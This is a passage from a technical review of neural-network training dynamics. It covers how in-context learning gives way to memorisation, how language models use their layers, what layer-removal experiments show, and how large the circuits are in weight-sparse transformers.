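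Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that prevent the collapse, or for a different code. One candidate code stores the program as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Its description length is close to the theoretical ideal, because it exceeds the program's length by little more than the logarithm of the maximum sequence length. But choosing tokens is a discrete search, so gradient descent can't be applied directly.

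## Does longer training replace the solution that was easiest to learn?

Shaw and colleagues' optimizer never reached the solution with the best score. Training sometimes does reach a better solution, but only after a long time with one that was easier to learn. Suppose solution A takes 1,000 steps to learn and leaves a loss of 0.2, while solution B takes 100,000 steps and leaves a loss of 0.1. If every run stops after 10,000 steps, all the networks will contain A, and training will seem to favor A over B, even though the runs only show that A is learned first.

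In grokking, a network memorizes its training data before it learns a general solution. In-context learning can follow the opposite order, with a general method appearing early and memorization later replacing it.

### Two ways to use a prompt

A model learns in context when it works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied small transformers on three in-context learning tasks (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). In the simplest task, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, with each ball returned before the next draw, and the model predicts the next ball.

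There are two good strategies. The model can count the balls in the prompt, which works for any urn. Or it can store the contents of all D urns in its weights, use the prompt to recognize the urn, and recall what is in it. Suppose training used two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the rest blue. The ideal versions of the two strategies then give these probabilities that the next ball is red:

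| Prompt | Counting | Recall | True share of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red in 5 draws, from a training urn | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 52 red in 100 draws, from a new urn | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Recall needs fewer draws to predict a training urn well, so it has the lower training loss. It fails badly on the new urn because it treats a slight excess of red as proof that the draws came from the 80% urn.

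In the second task, linear regression, the prompt gives inputs and outputs of one of D linear rules, and the model predicts the output for a new input. In the third, the prompt lists items with labels, and the model labels a noisy copy of one of them. It can find the matching item in the prompt or use a label memorized in training.

With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first came close to the general strategy and later moved towards recall, so their predictions on new tasks got better and then worse. Aaditya Singh, Stephanie Chan and others had described this pattern in 2023 and called it transience. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found a similar shift in models that had to infer a word's part of speech. The models relied on the word's position at first and on its identity later.

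The change from one solution to another can take many training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues looked for it with 512 urns by training for up to 10 million steps, 100 times their usual 100,000. Someone who stopped at 100,000 steps could easily have concluded that training favors counting.

### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change as a shift in the balance between two costs. They treat the trained network as a weighted average of the two ideal strategies, in which recall has the weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)). After N training steps,

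η = γ · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average training losses of the general and the memorizing strategy, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. The first term is the evidence for the memorizing strategy, which grows as training continues. The second is a fixed penalty for that strategy's greater complexity. Early in training the penalty is larger, so the network generalizes, but later the evidence outweighs the penalty and the network memorizes.

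A strategy's complexity is the smallest size that any of four compression programs achieved on its Python code and the data it needs. The memorizing strategy needs a table of all the training tasks, so its size grows with the number of tasks, D, while the code for counting stays the same length.

Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

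If α is 0.5, doubling the quantity in square brackets quadruples the time to the switch. Adding tasks increases the numerator of the fraction. It also decreases the denominator, because recall from a very large collection of urns gives nearly the same predictions as counting. The formula therefore predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments mostly confirmed this.

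The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. For each combination of task type, network width and prompt length, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a set of 11 networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted the three numbers to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. Over 72 such sets, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. It matched 92% of their classifications and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions for the urns. Dropping any of the three numbers made the fit clearly worse.

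The fit is impressive for so few parameters, but it depends on strong assumptions about gradient descent. It assumes that training acts like a Bayesian learner that learns less from each new example, as the usual power-law decline in loss suggests. It also assumes a built-in bias towards short programs, whose strength (β) must be fitted. Wurgaft and colleagues found that without this adjustment, the compressed sizes penalized complexity far too heavily. In three of the classification settings, they also had to multiply the size of the general strategy's code by five. The formula applies only after an initial period, because at step zero it gives nearly all the weight to the general strategy, even though the network has learned nothing.

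With a constant step size, many networks also stopped short of the full recall that the formula predicts. Gradually reducing the step size brought some runs closer to the prediction. In the regression task, this worked when the step size was built up over the first 500 steps, but not when it was built up over the first 5,000.

A good fit to behavior doesn't show that a preference for short programs causes the delay. The complexity term is a fixed amount that the evidence for recall has to exceed, and slow learning could produce the same curve. Adding tasks makes the table longer, but the network also sees each task less often and takes longer to memorize it.

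### Strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined how a network's internal workings changed during training. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. A prompt contained two images with their labels, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The network could predict the third image's label by copying the label of the matching image or by using the label it had learned for that class in training.

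Swapping the two labels in the prompt showed whether the network was matching images or relying on memory. A network that matches images gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Matching dominated after about 3 million training sequences, but memory had taken over by about 20 million.

The final strategy combined memory with context. The network had learned to use what it had memorized to choose which of the two labels in the prompt belonged to the new image. When the correct label was in the prompt but next to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the correct label wasn't in the prompt, the network found it only 0.08% of the time.

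Both strategies use the second layer to find the right label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. In matching, the first layer attaches to each label a record of the image just before it, so the second layer can compare that image with the new one. In the hybrid, the first layer processes each label separately, and the second layer picks the label that goes with the new image.

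Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining parts of the network from different stages of the same run. When they replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one it had at the end of training, the behavior hardly changed, except very early in training. When they kept the first layer from one stage and took the rest from later stages, the switch went no further than it had at the earlier stage. So the change from matching to memory took place almost entirely in the first layer.

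The sharing also helps explain why matching appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only matching works. The network got stuck on a long plateau, even though no other solution competed with matching. When they gave it the second layer from the end of the ordinary training run, it learned matching quickly.

That second layer came from a network that had once used matching, which could have explained why it was useful. A repeat of the test therefore used second layers from a network trained only on data where matching never works. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still enabled matching. Those taken earlier weren't developed enough, and those taken later had probably become too specialized.

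The network doesn't have to learn matching before the hybrid, though. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the preceding image, matching never appeared, and the hybrid developed on almost the same schedule. Even a one-layer transformer could learn the hybrid, but the two-layer network used both layers for it, so training didn't find the version with fewer sequential steps.

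They reproduced the race in a model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, trained by gradient descent on the loss

(‖a₀b₀c₀ − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d₀b₀c₀ − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

The zeros mark target values, and a product such as abc stands for the table of all products of one entry from each list. The first bracket represents matching, and the second factor represents the hybrid. Both depend on b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d. In the simulation, d has 160 entries and the other lists have 20 each, so d takes longer to learn.

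The first two parts are multiplied, so if μ were zero, perfecting either would bring their product to zero. With μ = 0.1, perfect matching still leaves some loss, which only the hybrid can remove. Gradient descent learns a, b and c first. Then d slowly improves, and the competition term pushes a back to zero. With μ = 0, matching stays permanently.

Singh and colleagues therefore tried to make matching last by making the comparison easier. In the original task, the matching image in the prompt is usually a different drawing of the same character. When they made the two images identical, matching no longer faded. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer, although the 12-layer run on the original task hadn't fully switched by the end of training.

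### Telling speed from preference

In both accounts, the later strategy replaces the earlier one because it has a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues say the earlier strategy comes first because it is simpler, while Singh and colleagues say it is because it is faster to learn and shares parts with the later one.

The Bayesian account better explains how the switch depends on the number of tasks. It also covers the urns, which a one-layer transformer can learn without the two-layer matching circuit. But it doesn't explain why matching is harder to learn when it is the only strategy that works. The shared layer explains this, at least in one small network.

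Some other evidence fits both explanations. Matching lasts when the images are identical, which could be because μ is then zero or because the difference in loss disappears from Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Singh and colleagues found that matching did not appear in a network that had already learned the hybrid from other data. This may reflect the network's history, but it also fits the Bayesian explanation, since a Bayesian learner would have counted the earlier data as evidence for the hybrid.

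A better test changes how fast the network learns one strategy without changing that strategy's loss or complexity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using sequences from K random processes, each with its own table of probabilities for moving between 10 states. The network could generalize by estimating the table from the prompt, or it could memorize the tables and recall the right one after recognizing the process. It went straight to memorizing when K was below about 94 and generalized first when K was higher.

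They then reduced the gradient for one part of the generalizing circuit without changing the network's computation, and the boundary roughly doubled. Neither strategy had become more complex or less accurate, so the change in learning speed must have moved the boundary. New values of α, β and γ fitted to the slowed network would describe the training procedure as much as the strategies.

The runs near the boundary support the same conclusion. Of 64 networks trained on 94 processes from different random starts, some developed the generalizing circuit early and the others did not develop it within 50,000 steps. The Bayesian formula predicts the same mixture in every run because it depends only on the training time and the set of tasks.

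Capacity matters later. Above 94 processes, the networks that generalized first eventually memorized too, but the delay grew steeply and seemed to become infinite at about 7,000 processes. Gibson and colleagues fitted it with

delay ∝ (7,000 − K)^(−2)

so going from 3,500 to 5,250 processes makes the wait four times as long. They attribute the limit to the part of the network that turns a recognized process back into its table. In a simplified version, removing one layer from that part lowered the limit tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

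Networks with 80 processes and networks with 200 should therefore both end up memorizing. They differ in what they do before that, and a short run would show only this earlier behavior.

### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the general solution can be an early, incomplete version of the memorizing one. They studied the regression task with kernel methods, which can't form circuits because their measure of similarity is fixed. Even these models learned to generalize and, with enough data, should go on to memorize. Related models with fixed random features did go on to memorize in experiments.

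They explain this by writing the memorizing solution as a sum of polynomials in the numbers in the prompt. The models learn the terms roughly in order of degree, much as networks learn a staircase function. The first-degree term applies the average training rule. The most important third-degree term multiplies each example's output by its input, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the new input. The sum is a rough estimate of the rule behind the prompt, even when that rule is new. Higher-degree terms pull the estimate towards the nearest training rule. A model that stops after learning the third-degree terms generalizes because it has underfitted its training data.

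The higher terms depend on how far the collection of training rules departs from a bell-shaped distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers. They kept the number of rules at 256 and adjusted the rules to reduce or remove their kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. With 30% of the usual kurtosis, memorization started later, and with none, the network generalized until the end of training.

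The length of the table doesn't easily explain this, because a table of 256 rules needs about as many bits in each case. The memorizing strategy's advantage in loss hardly changed either. But the theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and a model with fixed features can't reproduce the change in the first layer that Singh and colleagues observed.

### Large language models

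Language models usually train on text far more varied than a few thousand tasks, and developers stop training long before the loss levels off. The small experiments suggest that in these models, recall would replace in-context learning very late, if ever. Researchers can check this more directly using checkpoints from openly published training runs, which so far don't show either one consistently replacing the other.

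Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus on prompts in which a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers. In one test, the examples are arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60, so a model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

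The models also switched back and forth on reviews whose labels the prompt had reversed, a test close to Singh and colleagues' with swapped labels. Scores on ordinary tests stayed steady throughout. A single further training step barely changed a checkpoint's answers, so the switching wasn't just noise from one step to the next. The switching continued even after the models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule for dividing compute between model size and data recommends.

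Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which ones dominate. If so, there is no special reason to treat the last checkpoint as the solution training was converging on. After the same further training on mathematics, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on a hard science test, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

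In other studies, models learn a shortcut first and a better method later. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models learning to compare entities, such as countries by area, go through a phase of relying on how often each name occurs in text. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, but only later learned to retrieve labels by class. It could still copy after learning the second method.

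In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed such a change in more detail. Their prompts define word endings, such as -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". The model sees a word for "one big" thing and has to form the word for "many big" things from a new word, wug. The right answer is wug-or-nak, while copying the nearest example gives wug-or-um. To see what controlled the answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt.

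In OLMo-2-7B, the copied ending initially had more influence than the requested meaning. The requested meaning became the stronger influence between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but the model didn't beat chance on a four-way choice until about 1.5 trillion and couldn't write the right form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Its accuracy at a trillion tokens therefore didn't show that the change was already under way. Of sixteen other training runs, four ended clearly above chance and eleven did not. One larger OLMo-2 model switched early and then briefly switched back.

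## Do trained networks compute as little as they could?

In the in-context learning experiments, the later strategy replaced the earlier one because it had a lower loss. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two solutions with the same outputs have the same loss, even if one uses three layers and the other thirty.

The amount of computation needed to run the network doesn't change either. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, performs about 140 billion operations for each token, whether it is continuing "once upon a" or producing the last digit of a long multiplication. Attention adds some more, depending on the length of the text. Many newer models run only a few of their subnetworks ("experts") for each token, but designers usually fix that number in advance, so the computation per token stays constant.

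Depth limits how many layers a solution can use, but training doesn't reward using fewer. In an 80-layer network, a solution that has the answer after 10 layers has no advantage over one that has it after 70. If the spare layers could improve the predicted probabilities even slightly, the gradient would favor using them.

Any pressure to save computation must therefore be indirect. Weight decay penalizes the weights that a computation uses, and the many things a language model has to learn compete for the same neurons. These pressures affect how many parts a solution has, not how many operations the hardware performs.

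### A theorem that links weights to gates

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, makes the best theoretical case that training could still favor small computations. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it:

α_ℓ = α_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ σ(V_ℓ α_(ℓ−1))

Here α_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, W_ℓ and V_ℓ are tables of weights, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers add up their layers' outputs in the same way, but the theorem doesn't cover attention.

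The argument starts from pruning, which means deleting connections from a trained network. Suppose someone deletes each connection with some probability and scales up the survivors so that the average output stays the same. Each deletion causes an error, but the errors of independent deletions partly cancel. Let s_i be the typical rate at which the output changes with weight θ_i, and define

R = |θ₁|s₁ + |θ₂|s₂ + |θ₃|s₃ + …

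The best plan is to keep each connection with a probability proportional to its term in this sum. To a first approximation, R²/ε² connections are then enough to keep the typical error below ε. With R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 100 connections, whether the network started with a thousand or a billion. A few gates can imitate each remaining connection, so a network with a small R contains a small logic circuit. The rigorous proof has to control how deletions in different layers interact, so Jacot uses a stricter version of R based on worst-case sensitivities.

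Finding the smallest circuit for a function normally takes a brute-force search, because circuits are discrete, with no gradual path from one to another. Jacot's main discovery is that the problem becomes smoother for functions that are hard to approximate. Suppose that approximating a function to within ε takes at most c · ε^(−γ) gates. Halving the error then doubles this bound if γ = 1 and multiplies it by 16 if γ = 4. Jacot proves that when γ is above 2, the set of functions that meet such a bound is convex up to a constant factor, meaning that the average of any number of them needs at most a constant factor more gates than the bound for a single one.

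This is surprising, since averaging a thousand functions would seem to need a thousand circuits. The proof uses random sampling, as an opinion poll does. It combines many small, rough circuits for randomly chosen functions with a few large ones that supply the fine corrections. The table shows the computation needed for a target error of 1/16, leaving out constants.

| Error of each circuit | Functions sampled | Total gates if γ = 4 | Total gates if γ = 1 |
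|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 1/2 | 64 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 16,384 | 32 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 65,536 | 16 |
| Sum | | 87,296 | 496 |

With γ = 4, the single most precise circuit accounts for most of the computation, and the average takes only a third more than that circuit alone. With γ = 1, the sampling accounts for most of it, and the average takes 31 times as much computation as one precise circuit. The change happens at γ = 2 because random sampling (the Monte Carlo method) needs about 1/ε² samples. Jacot therefore calls the convex case "harder than Monte Carlo". He estimates that language models are far inside it, with γ around 18, based on how slowly their error falls with more data. The estimate is rough because his formula is for squared error and language models train on cross-entropy.

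The final theorem bounds R from both sides. Pruning turns a network with a small R into a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot constructs a network with a fairly small R from any small circuit, as long as the function it computes is smooth enough. Because the two bounds don't quite match, converting a circuit to a network and back can square its number of gates. So if the smallest circuit has a thousand gates, minimizing R guarantees only a circuit with about a million, again ignoring constants.

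The construction also gives more weight to gates in sequence than to gates in parallel. A hundred gates in one layer count as 100, but a chain of a hundred gates counts as 1,000. This would be a mild preference for shallow computation, although Jacot suspects that the extra weight comes from his method of proof.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize R. Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight regardless of what the weight does, so a large weight feeding a unit that never switches on adds its full square to the penalty but nothing to R. R also rises when the output changes sharply, so a sudden step has a high R even if a few gates can compute it. The ordinary norm is similarly large for the three-unit solution to modular addition, which needs enormous weights.

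Jacot also hasn't proved that gradient descent would minimize R if someone added it to the loss. His early results suggest that the main difficulty would be escaping saddles, with each escape adding roughly one new sub-circuit. This difficulty can be serious enough to keep ordinary gradient descent from finding the tiny circuit that computes parity on many unknown bits. Jacot expects learning in parts to work when the intermediate steps correlate with the final answer, as they do in a staircase function.

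### What the later layers of language models do

The theorem describes what training might do under a penalty that nobody uses. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured what existing models do. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and checked their main results on other models, including the Qwen 3 family. Most measurements used ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, so the averages come from very little text.

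In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. Csordás and colleagues compared the length of each addition with the length of the vector at that point. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Many layers in the first half partly cancelled what was already in the vector, while those in the second half mostly reinforced it.

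They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers above it added, so those layers weren't building much on one another. But it still changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They also skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half this way had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

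Csordás and colleagues examined the late layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the running vector at an intermediate layer. From about the middle of the model, the lens's top five tokens increasingly matched the model's final top five. The second half mainly adjusted the next-token probabilities, using information that was already there.

They call this wasteful, because most uses of a language model depend only on its top few predictions. But the training loss depends on the whole probability distribution and includes no penalty for using layers, so a layer that makes the probabilities slightly more accurate gives a lower loss than one that does nothing.

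Part of the drop in the second half has a simpler cause, which is that the running vector grows as layers add to it. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the running vector has a length of about 2 after four layers and about 8 after 64. The next layer's addition is then about half that length in the first case and an eighth in the second. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. Small contributions from late layers are therefore weak evidence that the model finishes its computation early.

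Comparing models of different depth helps test whether trained networks use as few layers as they could. The Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights has 28 layers, and the one with 14 billion has 48. If training kept the number of layers used to a minimum, the larger model might do the smaller one's computation in its first 28 layers, or fewer, and use the rest only for something new. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and measured how well each map predicted the large model's vectors. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers, though it could still be doing new computation in the parts of its vectors that the maps failed to predict.

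Stretching the same computation over more layers can lower the loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a regime in which layers take small steps along a smooth path. The error from using a finite number of steps then often falls as a power of the depth, much as a polygon with more sides follows a circle more closely. The training objective rewards this added precision without penalizing the extra operations.

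Models of protein sequences show a similar pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping late layers usually affected the rest of the computation much less than skipping early ones, and the difference grew with model size. The ESM3 model family was a partial exception, because skipping layers in its first half also had fairly small effects.

### Effective depth and harder problems

A model that saved computation where it could would presumably stop sooner on easy problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. They measured it on competition math problems of varying difficulty and factual questions that require a known number of steps, with 20 random examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

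Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to more models and put numbers on effective depth, the point where a model switches from building its answer to refining it. They used three definitions:

- the layer where additions change from cancelling the running vector to reinforcing it
- the layer where the gap between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones falls below half its maximum
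- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 30%

The table gives results as a share of total depth for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on the same grade-school math questions.

| Weights | Layers | Reinforcing begins | Gap halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
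| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The switch comes at a similar relative depth in the 28-layer and 64-layer models, so it comes many layers later in the deeper one. Task difficulty made little difference. By the first definition, the largest model switched at 69% of its depth on everyday text, 73% on grade-school math and 69% on competition math. Versions of these models trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't switch later either. Hu and colleagues conclude that such models reason better because they generate more tokens, each of which adds another full pass through the network, not because each pass goes deeper.

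How much of the model counts as "effective" depends on the definition, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For one 28-layer reasoning model, the second definition gives layer 20 on everyday text, layer 24 on competition math and layer 1 on grade-school math.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averages over many tokens and loose definitions of difficulty had hidden a real effect. They used short family stories in which the model must combine a chain of relations. For instance, if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, then Ann is Carl's grandmother. The answer is always a single token, and the length of the chain sets the difficulty. They tested 100 stories at each length from two to ten relations.

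Most of the smaller models showed no difference between short and long chains, and they answered poorly. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with about 7 billion weights, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for the easier stories. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and then restored the original vector at a single layer and token, to locate the information about that relation. Models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain was longer.

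The effect was clearer after further training on the stories. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 examples, either adjusting all the weights or making small changes to the attention layers only. When they adjusted all the weights, answers to longer chains appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they changed only the attention layers, answers appeared at about the same layer whatever the chain's length, although longer chains still used more layers to move information.

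Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models trained from scratch on math questions. In the four examples they examined, later steps of the calculation used deeper layers. They hadn't seen this in most examples from a fine-tuned Llama model. So transformers can learn to match depth to difficulty, but large language models do this weakly at best. Matching depth to difficulty doesn't save computation by itself, because the remaining layers still run.

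Nothing in the training of these models penalized using more layers, so something else must explain why easier answers appear in earlier layers. A chain of five relations needs more sequential steps than a chain of two, and the answer can't appear until the last step is complete. Easier answers can therefore appear earlier simply because they need fewer steps.

One result in Curth and colleagues' experiments is some evidence that trained networks don't compute as little as they could. The last sentence of the story names the two people whose relationship the model has to give. The fine-tuned models started combining relations before they reached that sentence, so some of this work could turn out to be useless. A programmer trying to minimize operations might wait for the question, but a transformer has to run all its layers on every token anyway.

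### Removing layers

If a network works just as well without some of its layers, it was computing more than it needed. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some language models and, after a short round of retraining, found little loss on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Performance on mathematical problems was much more sensitive to removing layers, as Csordás and colleagues point out.

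The answer also changes if one looks at the quantity that training minimizes. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) removed groups of consecutive layers from language models without retraining and measured perplexity on encyclopedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows some results for groups of four layers.

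| Model | Layers in model | Layers removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 26–29 | 19.3 | 38.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3–6 | 19.3 | 8,146 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 26–29 | 11.0 | 49.9 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 7–10 | 11.0 | 34.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 7–10 | 24.4 | 174 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 1–4 | 24.4 | 2,866 |

In Pythia-6.9B, removing late layers does far less damage than removing early ones, but removing four late layers still doubles the perplexity, which raises the loss by one bit per token. That is a large increase, since training can gain from improvements of a hundredth of a bit. In Amber-7B, removing four late layers does more damage than removing layers 7 to 10. Retraining would undo some of the damage, because the remaining layers would adapt. But the late layers do reduce the training loss, and someone who looks only at a knowledge test can miss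 this.

A common way to choose layers for removal is to look for neighboring layers whose running vectors are very similar, on the theory that similar layers do redundant work. This worked fairly well in the Pythia models. But a layer that changes the vector only slightly can still be important, and in Amber-7B similarity was almost useless for predicting how much damage removing a group of layers would do.

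### How large are the circuits?

Counting layers is a coarse way to measure a computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) counted individual connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They compared these sparse models with dense ones, in which nearly every weight is non-zero.

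The test used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The algorithm could delete nodes, which were single neurons, single channels inside attention, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the running vector. It deleted a node by fixing its value at its average over the training text. A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes. For example, a lone neuron that reads one number and writes one number has three nodes and two edges.

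Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. The sparse circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records which kind they are. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the nodes in the circuits, performance on the tasks dropped sharply, which shows that the model relied on those circuits.

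Ordinary training therefore doesn't find the smallest circuits that a transformer can learn for these tasks. However, the factor of 16 depends partly on how circuit size is measured. The algorithm removes nodes, not single edges, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between its remaining nodes, including those too small to matter. The sparse models were also wider than dense ones with the same number of non-zero weights, so a dense network of fixed width may not have room for all the small circuits at once.

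When Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models for longer, on more text, the loss improved but the circuits generally got larger.

Weight decay may contribute to large circuits because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. Suppose four neurons already carry the same signal. Reading it from one of them with a weight of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while reading it from all four with weights of ¼ adds only ¼ in total. The second option has four times as many edges but a smaller penalty. A penalty on absolute values, which is closer to Jacot's R, would be the same for both.

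Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found signs of this kind of spreading. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for the contexts where the deletion mattered. They counted a rule as successful only if it also held reliably on new text. Rules succeeded for 9.6% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on short stories. Very few weights in the dense model made a large difference when deleted. Its computations apparently depend on many small contributions, which adds no computation at run time.

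A model with small circuits can still take a great deal of computation to run. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. A sparse model has to be much larger to reach the same loss, and current hardware is built for dense matrices. The 9-edge string-closing circuit takes little computation only if someone extracts it and runs it alone.

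A small circuit can also be inexact. One task was to decide whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. The sparse model's circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough, whereas a programmer would keep a running count of the open brackets. The circuit needs very few parts because attention already computes averages. But a long list dilutes the average, and Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar shortcut inside a much larger circuit.

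### Why shallow solutions come first

Many observations still suggest that networks tend to use shallow computation, and the classic evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Robert Baldock, Hartmut Maennel and Behnam Neyshabur introduced a measure called prediction depth. At each layer, they classified an image using the training images whose internal values were most similar at that layer. An image's prediction depth is the first layer where this guess matches the network's final answer and stays the same in all later layers.

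On average, the network learned images with a low prediction depth earlier in training and was more likely to classify them correctly. This correlation helps identify difficult or mislabeled images, but it doesn't explain why the network learns the low-depth images first. Training might favor shallow solutions because they use less computation, or gradient descent might simply reach them sooner.

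The second explanation needs no price on depth, and Kim and Lim's measurements point to how it could work. They looked for computation that exists only when several layers act together. For two layers, this is the change in the second layer's output when the first is switched off. For larger groups, they subtracted everything that any smaller group could account for, and divided the rest by the size of the last layer's output. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, the result was 0.30 for pairs of neighboring layers and 0.02 for groups of six. By the last checkpoint they measured, it was 0.54 for pairs and 1.40 for groups of six. (Values above 1 are possible because the measure combines the results of many partial runs.)

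An untrained transformer behaves almost like a collection of separate shallow networks. Gradient descent can immediately start improving a solution that needs only one or two layers. A solution that needs six layers acting together improves slowly at first, because the interaction between those layers starts out very weak and early gradient steps have little to amplify. In Pythia-1.4B, the joint computation across layers stayed near its starting level until the model had trained on about 2 billion tokens.

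Joint computation grew after that, and the late checkpoints also help distinguish between the explanations. If training penalized depth, it should add little joint computation between layers, or remove it where possible. Yet joint computation ended above its starting level in all seven models and for every group size from two to six. The models also relied on it. Deleting the part that depended on three neighboring layers in Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity 809-fold, while deleting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, but deleting the joint part raised perplexity more in every case.

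In the Pythia model that Kim and Lim mapped in detail, the cooperation was concentrated in the earlier part of the network, which fits reasonably well with the weak late layers that Csordás and colleagues found. Kim and Lim leave open whether the cooperation makes new abilities possible or results from learning them.

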